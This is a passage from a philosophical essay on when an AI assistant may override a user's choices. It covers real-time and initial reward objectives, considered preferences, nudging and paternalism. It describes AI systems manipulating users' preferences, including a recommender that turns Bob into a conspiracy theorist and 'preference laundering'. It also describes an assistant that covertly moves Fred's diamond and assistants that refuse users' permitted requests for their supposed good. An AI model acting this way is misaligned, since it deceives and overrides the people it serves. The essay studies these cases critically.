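If it doesn't matter when Alice has a desire, her past desires should count too. Some are easy to set aside because they were conditional on her still having them. People who want to go swimming in the evening, for example, usually mean to go only if they still feel like it. Other desires aren't conditional in this way. Parfit imagines that for fifty years he wants above all to help save Venice, and wants this even if he later stops caring about the city. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop caring. If strength and duration both count,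 fifty years of desire may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. In that case he ought to keep paying into the Venice fund, although he will never again want to.

Parfit finds this hard to believe, and so will most people. Suppose Alice spent ten years as a vegetarian who wanted never to eat meat again, whatever she might later think. At a hundredth of a unit for each day, those years would count against the burger by more than 36 units. But if the assistant ignores that desire because she no longer has it, someone can ask why it counts next week's regret, which she doesn't have yet. Parfit suggests that we might have reason to ignore a desire if the person dropped it after changing their mind, but that doesn't cover every case. He wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 to 24, then lost interest without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile.

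Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks that past values sometimes count in present decisions. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to take up a university place in physics. She would not have the place without her earlier sacrifices, so Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable for her to give some weight to the values that led her to make them. He also argues that a person can have an obligation to give past values some weight.

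Pettigrew's general proposal is that a person should decide by taking a weighted average of what she values at different times. Let $w$ be the weight on Alice's preferences tonight, with the rest shared equally among the ten later days. The burger then scores

$$4w - (1 - w) = 5w - 1$$

With equal weights, $w$ is one eleventh and the burger loses. The burger wins if $w$ is more than one fifth. Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights, though a person might reasonably give more weight to times when her memories, beliefs and values are close to her present ones. The book is about how people should decide for themselves, so the weights are theirs to set. If an assistant asked Alice for her weights, she could name any $w$ above one fifth, and the assistant could hardly refuse her the burger. If the assistant set the weights itself, it would take over the part of the decision that Pettigrew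 leaves to her.

### When an action changes the preferences that judge it

Some choices change what a person will want. Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single, so asking what she will want later doesn't help her choose. Bykvist argues that her attitudes toward the life she doesn't lead are irrelevant. Suppose she would rate her marriage at 4 while married and her single life at 2 while single. On his view, she should compare those two numbers and marry, even though, once married, she would rate being single at 6.

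An assistant's actions can have effects like this on its user. To study them, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an AI system that takes a series of actions. They call their version a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, and it has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states that the outside world can be in, such as what food Alice has at home.
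- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state, $\theta$, includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI, which always includes doing nothing in the examples below.
- $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the person, given their current states and the AI's action.
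- $R_\theta$ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to action $a$ when it takes the world from $s$ to $s'$.

In the model of Milli and colleagues, $\theta$ was a fixed list of weights for the robot to discover. Here it can change, and the AI can change it through $T$. The score Alice gives on Monday to a burger eaten on Friday can differ from the score she gives it on Friday. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In such a situation, the designer has to choose which reward function to use to score each step.

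### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong with the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob dislikes the theories, scoring being shown one at −100 and being left alone at +10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his original state.

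Suppose the designer scores each step by the preferences that Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. Over $H$ steps, the AI maximises

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone scores 10 × 10 = 100, while showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. An AI maximising the total should therefore change him, as it should over any period longer than two steps. By his original preferences, ten steps of conspiracy theories score −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

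The second half of Alice's story, in which the assistant soothes her worries until she is content, has the same structure. If she never regrets the burger, its score rises from −6 to +4, so the assistant should soothe her and then order it. Doing this still works against the Alice who first asked for help, because it removes the concern that made her ask.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an aim of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a commercial or political form of this shaping, in which a system gradually shifts what its users want towards its own ends while appearing to serve them.

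There is some evidence that conversations with AI can have lasting effects of this kind. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on which way the chatbot argued. The changes lasted at least two weeks and grew over that time. They are much smaller than turning someone into a conspiracy theorist, but an assistant that talks to its user every day has many more chances to influence them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that people's relationships with AI keep changing what alignment has to aim at, because they shape both what people want and how they judge what they get.

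A defender of the real-time reward could say that if Bob's scores are right, he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. If that seems wrong, perhaps he should have scored the first conspiracy theory lower. To protect himself over ten steps, he would have to score it below −800. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end. The defence also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same before and after Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, which philosophers dispute.

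Pettigrew objects to the same kind of sum in a human case. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values fairly well, or a police officer. Police work would make her value conformity much more, and would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would have. If she should choose whatever gives the most total satisfaction, judged at each time by the values she has then, she must join the police, however much her values would change. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she values now, and asks what it would mean for her to value something she would give up so readily.

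### Fixing the initial preferences

The obvious remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start, so that the AI gains nothing by making her easier to please. With this initial reward, the AI leaves Bob alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

If a user starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest, the AI will try to change him back, because it is still scored by his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people for their preferences periodically may not help, because someone whose preferences the AI has locked in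 will ask for more of the same.

An AI that maximises a person's initial preferences can even have a reason to change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he will hate being a poet once he is one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he scores each step at −10.

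Pursuing such ambitions can be reasonable. Pettigrew describes Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but knows that she will stop caring once it is finished. She will never have the finished novel while she still wants it, so the real-time reward would count against writing it. Yet it seems perfectly rational for her to write the book. Derek's case is worse because he will be miserable and because the push comes from his assistant.

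### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring the AI's behaviour and find that each can lead to harmful influence or leave the AI unable to do much.

| Objective | What sets the score | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The preferences held at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The preferences held at the end | Ignores any earlier objection, so it favours changing Bob even over a single step |
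| Initial reward | The preferences held at the start | Locks in bad preferences, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had at each step without the AI | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The preferences held at each step, with the AI forbidden to alter how they develop | Leaves doing nothing as the only option in most of the examples |
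| Myopic reward | Present preferences about the present step only | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to decide which set is correct, and can still lead the AI to change it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's behaviour at least as high as doing nothing | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

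The myopic reward prevents some kinds of influence because an AI gains nothing from later steps, and so has no reason to plan ahead to change people. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that an AI maximizing the real-time reward will permanently change a person if it plans far enough ahead and she would be more satisfied on average after the change than she could be without it. But a short horizon also makes an AI ignore later harms. An AI that picks stories for a news site will choose clickbait if it considers only the next click, but with a longer horizon it can learn that clickbait drives readers away.

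The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable, which means that no version of the person would have reason to wish the AI had done nothing. Among the options that meet this condition, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for one set of preferences without making it worse for another. However, an objection from any possible version of the person is enough to block an action. This protects Bob, but it could prevent Alice's assistant from either supporting her diet or ordering her burger.

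Carroll and colleagues also explain why a better formula may not be enough. Diana is scrolling on the couch, too tired to want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she feels energetic and thinks it should always nudge her, even when she is tired and doesn't want it to. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with nudging in place of showing conspiracy theories and the tired Diana in place of the original Bob. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to what happens to Bob, but a general formula that uses only the scores and how they change must treat the two alike. An AI that maximizes the real-time reward changes both people, and one that follows ParetoUD leaves Diana on the couch. Telling the cases apart requires someone to judge which changes are legitimate, and nudging Diana could itself be paternalistic.

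The same difficulty arises with real data. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's answers to moral questions can change significantly over time, and raises the question of which answers an AI should follow. The later answers are a better guide if people have thought harder about the cases, but the AI should perhaps ignore a change that has some illegitimate cause. The designer therefore has to know why the answers differ before choosing between them.

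Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest aligning a general-purpose assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of a person's preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards. Whether a good assistant orders Alice's burger would then depend on the standards agreed for choices like hers.

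### Why consulting only present preferences is not deference

To avoid the trouble that later preferences cause, a designer might tell the assistant to consider only what Alice prefers now. The assistant could still override her present choice, because her preferences tonight include some about next week. Suppose that when she orders the burger, she already counts each of the ten days of regret as half a unit against it. Her present preferences then give the burger a score of 4 − 5 = −1. She orders it anyway, perhaps because she can't resist the smell from next door. Under the designer's rule, the assistant should refuse the order, even though it has considered only preferences she already has.

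The designer could narrow the target further and count only what Alice now wants for tonight. She would get the burger this time. But if she chose the salad for her health on another evening, when she would enjoy the burger more, the assistant would ignore her reason and she would not get the salad.

Derek has a similar problem. He currently prefers to write poetry, but he isn't writing any. An assistant with the myopic reward considers only his present preferences, yet it still tries to change how he lives. It might do this by encouraging him, which he may not mind. But if he told it to stop, it would treat his instruction only as evidence about how much he wants to be a poet.

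If Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist and asks for more conspiracy theories, a deferential assistant will still supply them. But it has no reason to make him ask. If its task is to act on whatever he chooses, it does equally well whether he asks for conspiracy theories or football scores. That would change if the designer made it maximise some measure of deference, such as the number of orders obeyed over a year. The assistant would then have a reason to influence Bob again, because it would do better if he gave more orders that were easy to obey.

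## Overriding a present choice for the sake of considered preferences

Suppose Alice picks up a glass of water at the restaurant without knowing that someone has poisoned it. If she drinks, she gets what she chose, the contents of that glass, but not what she wants. A theory on which satisfying any preference is good for the person who has it would have to count the drink as good for her. To avoid this, many philosophers and economists idealise preferences, measuring a person's good by her considered preferences, the ones she would have if she were informed and reasoning well.

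An assistant that serves considered preferences can have grounds to override Alice's choice even if she would never regret it. In the earlier calculation, the burger scored −6 because she was going to regret eating it. But if she would have refused the burger had she known more about heart disease, eating it goes against her considered preferences, even if she never learns more or regrets it.

The example of Alice's poisoned glass supports only a limited form of overriding a choice for the sake of considered preferences. Alice already prefers not to be poisoned, so an assistant that knocks the glass out of her hand is serving a preference she has now. Idealising goes further when a person would, if informed, want something that none of her present preferences favours.

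### Manifest and true preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any based on false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotions. True preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thinks we should use true preferences in moral judgments.

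This seems to conflict with another of Harsanyi's principles, preference autonomy. When we decide what is good or bad for someone, Harsanyi writes, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Yet someone who tells Alice that her true preference is for the salad is setting aside her present choice on the grounds that it isn't what she really wants. Harsanyi answers that calling something bad for a person makes sense only if it means that his own preferences "at some deeper level" conflict with what he is trying to achieve.

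That answer works for the poisoned glass, where Alice already has the deeper preference, but it works less well for the definition as a whole. Suppose a thorough education in music would make Alice love opera, which now bores her. By the definition, she has a true preference for opera, even though she doesn't prefer it at any level tonight and the education would create the preference. Such a preference is hers only in the sense that a better-informed version of her would have it.

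Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* uses the term "informed preferences" and gives a medical example. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which is useless against the type he has. Medicine A would cure him, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi counts only what a person would want now if informed, and leaves out past and future preferences. Alice's regret next week would therefore matter only if an informed Alice would care about it tonight.

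### The informed adviser and the two boxes

The philosopher Peter Railton puts the idea in terms of advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states the view this way: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. What my informed self would want for itself may not suit me, because an informed person may have different needs. An Alice who knew everything about cooking would not need a cookery class, but she could still want the actual Alice to take one.

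The best-known version of this idea in AI safety comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Yudkowsky explains in several ways why handing over box A wouldn't help Fred. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and will wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

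These explanations lead to the same conclusion about Fred, but not about Alice and the opera. If she asks for a ticket to a comedy, she will enjoy it, won't wish she had gone elsewhere, and will get the funny evening she wanted. Only the last explanation, about what she would choose if she knew more, favours the opera. Theories of considered preferences rely on that explanation.

The full proposal concerns humanity as a whole. A superintelligent AI would act where people's wishes agree once it has extrapolated them to what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by its distance from the person's present outlook:

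- At short distance, she would readily agree if someone explained it to her. Fred's box is an example.
- At medium distance, she would need extended education and argument before it became obvious.
- At long distance, her present self would find it incomprehensible.

Applied to one user, these ideas give an argument for overriding her:

1. What is good for Alice is what she would want if she were informed and reasoned well.
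2. Her assistant can estimate what that is.
3. What she now chooses departs from the estimate.
4. So the assistant should act on the estimate instead of her choice.

The argument is convincing for the poisoned glass. Alice is about to drink, and anyone who knows about the poison can tell that she would not want to if she knew about it too. The argument is harder to defend when Alice differs from her informed self by more than one plain fact.

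### Whether there is one informed Alice

The first premise assumes that there is a single answer to what Alice would want if she were informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this way of defining a person's good is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the informed Alice would have to know what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends partly on not knowing about the alternatives. Contentment in a secluded religious community may depend on never having wanted anything else, and someone who remembers ten years in the city can't have that experience. If Alice tries the lives one after another, each affects how she experiences the next. If she forgets each before starting the next, she still has to weigh them all at the end, from a point of view outside all of them.

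Connie Rosati similarly objects that informing someone so thoroughly changes who she is. How a person responds to a fact depends partly on her temperament. The informed Alice must have some temperament, and a cautious Alice may give different advice from a bold one. The actual Alice can also ask why she should care what this other person wants for her. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, or could care about in ordinary good conditions, when she is free of distress and aware of the available information.

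Yudkowsky describes a similar case in which Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would need years of education before he could say how to program one. Those years could produce different versions of Fred with different answers, and it isn't clear that today's Fred would recognise any of them as himself.

A defender of the premise can accept these objections and weaken the premise slightly. Perhaps some lives can't be ranked, so if half the possible informed Alices would move to the country and half would stay in the city, neither life is better for her. And perhaps she needs only the information relevant to her choice, so she can choose dinner without knowing what it's like to be a nun. I think these replies are reasonable, but they narrow what the premise can justify.

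 The assistant could override Alice only where her possible informed selves agree, and where it takes modest information to bring them to agreement.

Shemmer adds that my informed self can't want me to want something it would be irrational for me to want, and that I need some rational way of coming to want it. So what my informed self could reasonably want for me depends on what it could reliably convey to me. If nothing an informed Alice could tell the actual Alice would give her good reason to want an evening at the opera, it is hard to see how the opera can be what is good for her tonight.

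### Whether a consistent chooser lies beneath the mistakes

The second premise is that the assistant can estimate Alice's considered preferences. Economists have tried to do this by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, a method known as preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They see no psychological grounds for believing that this inner agent exists.

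In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for the same sums, and their median was $7.12. Suppose an assistant gets an offer of $5 for Alice's mug. If she resembles the typical student, she would refuse when she thinks of the sale as losing a mug, and accept when she thinks of it as choosing between a mug and cash. She knows the same facts either way. It may be irrational for the wording to matter so much, but the assistant can't tell from that which valuation is the mistake.

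In another experiment, closer to the burger example, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. The time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason to prefer a chocolate bar next week. But again, the inconsistency doesn't make the apple the correct choice.

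Even a perfect reasoner might not settle which preferences purification should attribute to a person. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings along with the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a computer's memory. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but no known formula converts health and enjoyment into a single ranking. If his reasoning leaves the choice open, he breaks no rule of reason by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. He could also invent a ranking for the sake of consistency, but it would hardly be a preference that Joe had all along.

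*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This defense doesn't assume that there is a rational agent inside her, so it answers the complaint about psychology. But consistency is a weak requirement, met both by someone who would always keep the mug rather than take $5 and by someone who would always sell it at that price.

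Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. An assistant has good reason to switch Alice to the cheaper tariff because price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs, but there is no such ranking of cake and fruit.

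### Estimating preferences that nobody has

Even when considered preferences exist, an assistant can't observe them. Harsanyi calls them theoretical constructs. An assistant that learns from noisy orders can check its predictions against the next order, but there is no record of what Alice would say after perfect reflection.

Infante and colleagues describe one attempt to calculate considered preferences, for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered a survey about risky treatments, and her answers conflict. The method estimates how far she exaggerates losses and distorts probabilities, then removes both effects. But if she would still dread losses after a year's thought, the correction removes something that matters to her.

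AI developers face the same problem when they train assistants for users' long-term well-being, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* and *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* recommend. Developers can collect the ratings users give, but not the ratings users would give if fully informed, so they need a substitute, such as asking users again a month later or having another model predict what they would think on reflection. If the substitute is wrong, users' complaints may not correct it, because a system built to discount their actual preferences can discount their complaints too.

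Asking Alice whether she now agrees is also an unreliable check, because the assistant can influence her answer. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They add that there may be no sharp line between the two, for instance when someone selects facts to support a case. They also note that developers can reward a model directly for persuading its readers. If an assistant is rewarded whenever Alice comes to endorse its estimate, it could improve the estimate, but it could also just get better at persuading her.

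Supporters of extrapolation share some of this worry. Yudkowsky wants an early AI of this kind to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, when people's wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable to extrapolate. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the proposal is for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

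Yudkowsky also suggests that distant extrapolations should have more power to stop an action than to start one. If our future selves would inexplicably adore cheesecake, that is a reason to prevent people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to make everyone eat it. This is a sensible precaution against large mistakes. For a single user, however, the rule would make refusing to order Alice's burger easier to justify than ordering her a salad she didn't ask for, even though refusing already overrides her choice.

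### Better off, as judged by themselves

The third premise is that Alice's choice departs from what she would want if informed, and someone has to judge whether it does. Economists and legal scholars have argued about who that should be in a debate over nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented without removing any of them, such as by putting fruit at the front of the counter. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say they want to make people better off, "as judged by themselves".

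Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, finds two meanings in *Nudge*'s phrase "as judged by themselves". In the first, the judge is the actual person, who admits to acting against her better judgement. Thaler's dinner guests, for example, were filling up on cashew nuts and thanked him for taking the bowl away. In the second, the judge is the person as she would be with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This covers Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and always believed he was eating sensibly. Sugden argues that the second reading is plainly paternalistic, because it replaces Bill's opinion with an expert's, and that the first applies to far fewer people than *Nudge* is meant to cover.

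To show why, Sugden imagines asking Jane, who knows what dieticians advise, why she usually takes the cake. She might say that every day she resolves to avoid it and then can't resist. Or she might say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that experts keep changing their advice, or that her grandparents were fat and lived to an old age. A psychologist could find a bias behind several of these answers, but Jane admits a mistake only in the first. Even if she breaks a resolution, she may say that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about them.

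Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that the phrase is meant to restrain paternalism, not to rebut the charge of it. It limits paternalism to means and leaves ends to the chooser. A GPS device, for example, is designed to find a better route than the driver would, but to a destination the driver picks. Sunstein also thinks that self-control problems are common. In an online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some self-control problem.

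Sugden (2017), in a response also titled *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that the survey set a very low bar, since it asked about any issue, large or small, in any part of life. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a self-exclusion button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly 0.1% of users. This measure probably undercounts, because people can recognise a problem and do nothing about it.

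Sunstein and Sugden disagree more deeply about people who have no settled preference. In Sunstein's example, Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation. If his doctor stresses what Thomas could lose by refusing, he has the operation and is content. If the doctor stresses what Thomas could lose by agreeing, he declines and is equally content. Sunstein accepts that Thomas's own judgement can't be used to choose between these outcomes, and that someone has to inquire directly into his welfare. He still thinks the phrase "as judged by themselves" rules out any nudge whose result Thomas would dislike. Sugden doubts that it does even this. Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis just before surgery and wish he had decided differently, so his verdict depends on which description he saw last.

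An assistant that explains the operation to Thomas is in the doctor's position. It has to mention some things first and stress some more than others. If it then uses his approval to check whether it served him well, it may only be measuring the effect of its own wording.

Alice's case depends on what she says when she orders. If she says she knows she shouldn't and would thank the assistant for refusing, she resembles Thaler's guests, and both Sunstein and Sugden accept that such a person can be better off by her own judgement. If she says, like Jane, that she isn't obsessive about her resolutions, an assistant that refuses her is relying on its own view of whether to believe what she said earlier or what she says now.

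### Telling Alice and overruling her

Even if the first three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the assistant should override the person's choice. Alice will put the glass down if someone tells her about the poison, Fred will ask for box B once he knows where the diamond is, and Ron will presumably take medicine A. An assistant that corrects a false belief can then do what the person asks. It needs to act against the person's choice only when there is no time to explain, as with Mill's man on the damaged bridge.

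An assistant that cares only about the outcome, however, has no particular reason to explain. Yudkowsky's ways to help Fred include advising him to ask for box B and quietly moving the diamond into box A. If the diamond is worth 100 units and there is a 5% chance that Fred will ignore the advice, advising him scores 95 and moving the diamond scores 100. Such an assistant should therefore move the diamond, unless an informed Fred would mind being managed this way.

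Explaining is less likely to help Jane, because she already knows what the dieticians would tell her. Suppose the assistant tells Alice everything relevant about the burger, and she understands it and orders the burger anyway. Her choice is now the best available evidence of what an informed Alice wants. To keep believing that an informed Alice wouldn't want the burger, the assistant has to maintain that she still isn't informed enough or is reasoning badly. That may be true if she relies on her grandparents' long lives and ignores the statistics. But if she simply cares more about dinner than about old age, she has no false belief to correct, and the assistant would be replacing her judgement with another one by overriding her.

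Sugden accuses *Nudge* of arguing this way about obesity. He says the book assumes that obese people must be making errors of reasoning because their diets are so clearly bad for them, but doesn't identify those errors. If an assistant argued this way, Alice could never show it that it was wrong about her, because it could attribute every disagreement to another mistake of hers. It would claim to serve her preferences while acting on its own view of her interests.

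Yudkowsky thinks that between human beings, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of meddling. He doesn't extend the rule to a powerful AI. He compares an AI that followed it to a genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred angrily tells it to stop arguing. He thinks giving Fred such a genie is little better than shooting him. The example is a strong objection to granting lethal wishes on demand, but much of its force comes from Fred's failure to understand the danger. It is less clear what the genie should do for someone who understands the danger and still wants the wish granted.

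Harsanyi is more willing to accept an informed person's decision. If a drug addict concludes after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he keeps taking it. If he concludes, equally carefully, that he would be better off continuing, we have to accept that too. We also have to accept a dying patient's decision to take painkillers, and Freud's decision to refuse strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. But Harsanyi accepts these decisions only if the person has considered the facts carefully, which people rarely do before ordering dinner. If Alice knows all about the burger but orders it on a whim, her assistant could still conclude that she would have chosen the salad if she had thought about it for longer.

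## What it means to treat a person's choice as decisive

An assistant that works out what is best for Alice may bring her the burger because refusing would upset her or because she values running her own life. She then gets the burger because she asked for it. Groll (2012) argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that treating a person this way can still fail to respect her.

### Two patients who refuse the same operation

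Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. The surgery to insert it has minimal risks and large benefits. Bob understands this but thinks the surgery isn't worth the risk, and he refuses it. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor should not operate, though the doctor may try to change Bob's mind.

Carl needs the same tube and also refuses, but he isn't competent to decide. He is somewhat confused about where he is, doesn't adequately grasp the risks and benefits, and suspects his doctor of conspiracies. But he understands that the tube requires surgery, and he insists that he doesn't want it. He has never been competent, so he left no earlier instructions, and a surrogate has to decide for him. She decides against surgery because he so clearly doesn't want it.

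Neither man gets the tube, because each refused it. But Bob's refusal is like an order that only he has the authority to give. Once he gives it, it is no longer the doctor's place to ask whether surgery would be good for him. Groll calls a will structurally decisive when it settles what others may do by setting aside considerations of the person's good. Carl can't give such an order, so his surrogate has to ask what is best for him, weighing his refusal among other things. Carl's will is substantially decisive, because following it turns out to be best for him on balance.

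Following Carl's will could be good for him in two ways. Forcing surgery on him might cause so much distress that it would do him more harm than good. This is especially so with a treatment like dialysis, which needs his continued cooperation. Groll also thinks that shaping his own life may be part of what makes Carl's life go well, even if he can't make medical decisions. So someone who says the tube would be good for Carl without considering what he wants has assessed only part of what is good for him.

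Now suppose that Bob's doctor reasons like Carl's surrogate. She counts Bob's wish as one part of what is good for him, concludes that he is better off without the surgery, and tells him that she has decided against it because he doesn't want it. Bob can reasonably object that it was never her decision. She is doing what he wants because he wants it, but she has treated him like Carl, as someone who needs another person to decide for him.

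Many definitions of paternalism miss this because they require the paternalist to act against the other person's will. They also don't easily cover the case of Sabina, who secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest would be upset to find out, but the possibility has never occurred to him, so he has no will on the matter for her to oppose. Groll therefore bases his definition on how the paternalist decides, so that A acts paternalistically towards B when A acts for B's good without treating B's will as structurally decisive. By this definition, Carl's surrogate also acts paternalistically, but she does nothing wrong, because Carl's will isn't the kind that should settle the question.

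### An assistant that obeys because obeying scores best

Let $W(a)$ be the effect of action $a$ on Alice's good, leaving aside whether she gets her way, and let $v$ be how good it is for her to have her choice followed. An assistant that gives her choice $c$ only this kind of importance maximises

$$S(a) = W(a) + v\cdot\mathbf{1}[a = c]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = c]$ is 1 if $a$ is what she chose and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, ten days of regret gave the burger a score of −6. If $v$ is 7, it now scores +1, and the assistant orders it. But if her regret would last twelve days, the burger scores 4 − 12 + 7 = −1, and the assistant refuses. Alice's request is the same in both cases. If her choice were structurally decisive, two more days of regret would make no difference.

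The designer could set $v$ at 1,000, so that the assistant almost always obeys. But having her way over dinner isn't worth that much to Alice, so the number would be false as a claim about her good. It would also give the assistant a reason to prompt her to give more orders, just as a target for the number of orders obeyed would.

However competent Alice is, this assistant treats her as the surrogate treats Carl. Evidence of her competence might lead it to trust her more or raise $v$, but her choice remains one factor in its assessment of what is good for her. Groll is writing about people, whose attitudes can be disrespectful, and it is doubtful that software has such attitudes. But even if it has none, Alice gets her way only while the calculation favours her choice, and the people who built the assistant have made her choices subject to its review.

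Some guardianship laws create a similar arrangement between people. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses the distinction to explain two ways of helping people with cognitive disabilities. In supported decision-making, a person gets help understanding her options, then decides for herself. In surrogate decision-making, someone else decides, but may have to follow her wishes closely. Under a 2019 law in the Australian state of Victoria, surrogates must give effect to the person's will and preferences where practicable, unless this would cause her serious harm. She will usually get what she wants, but Barclay points out that she still doesn't make the decision. An assistant that satisfies preferences acts, at best, as a conscientious surrogate of this kind.

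### Orders, evidence and standing

The idea that one reason can rule out acting on another comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who called such reasons exclusionary. Van Oosterum explains it with Raz's example of Ann, a banker who has to decide on an investment after an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own judgement of the arguments, though it doesn't count for or against the investment itself.

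An exclusionary reason can exclude some considerations and not others. Colin, another of Raz's characters, promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education based only on the son's interests. The promise rules out considering his own convenience, but not justice to other people. Bob's refusal similarly excludes only his own good. Groll adds that Bob's right to refuse surgery doesn't give him a right to demand it, since a doctor may have reasons not to operate that are unrelated to Bob's good. Likewise, an assistant that treats Alice's choices as structurally decisive could refuse an order because it would hurt someone else, but not for Alice's own good.

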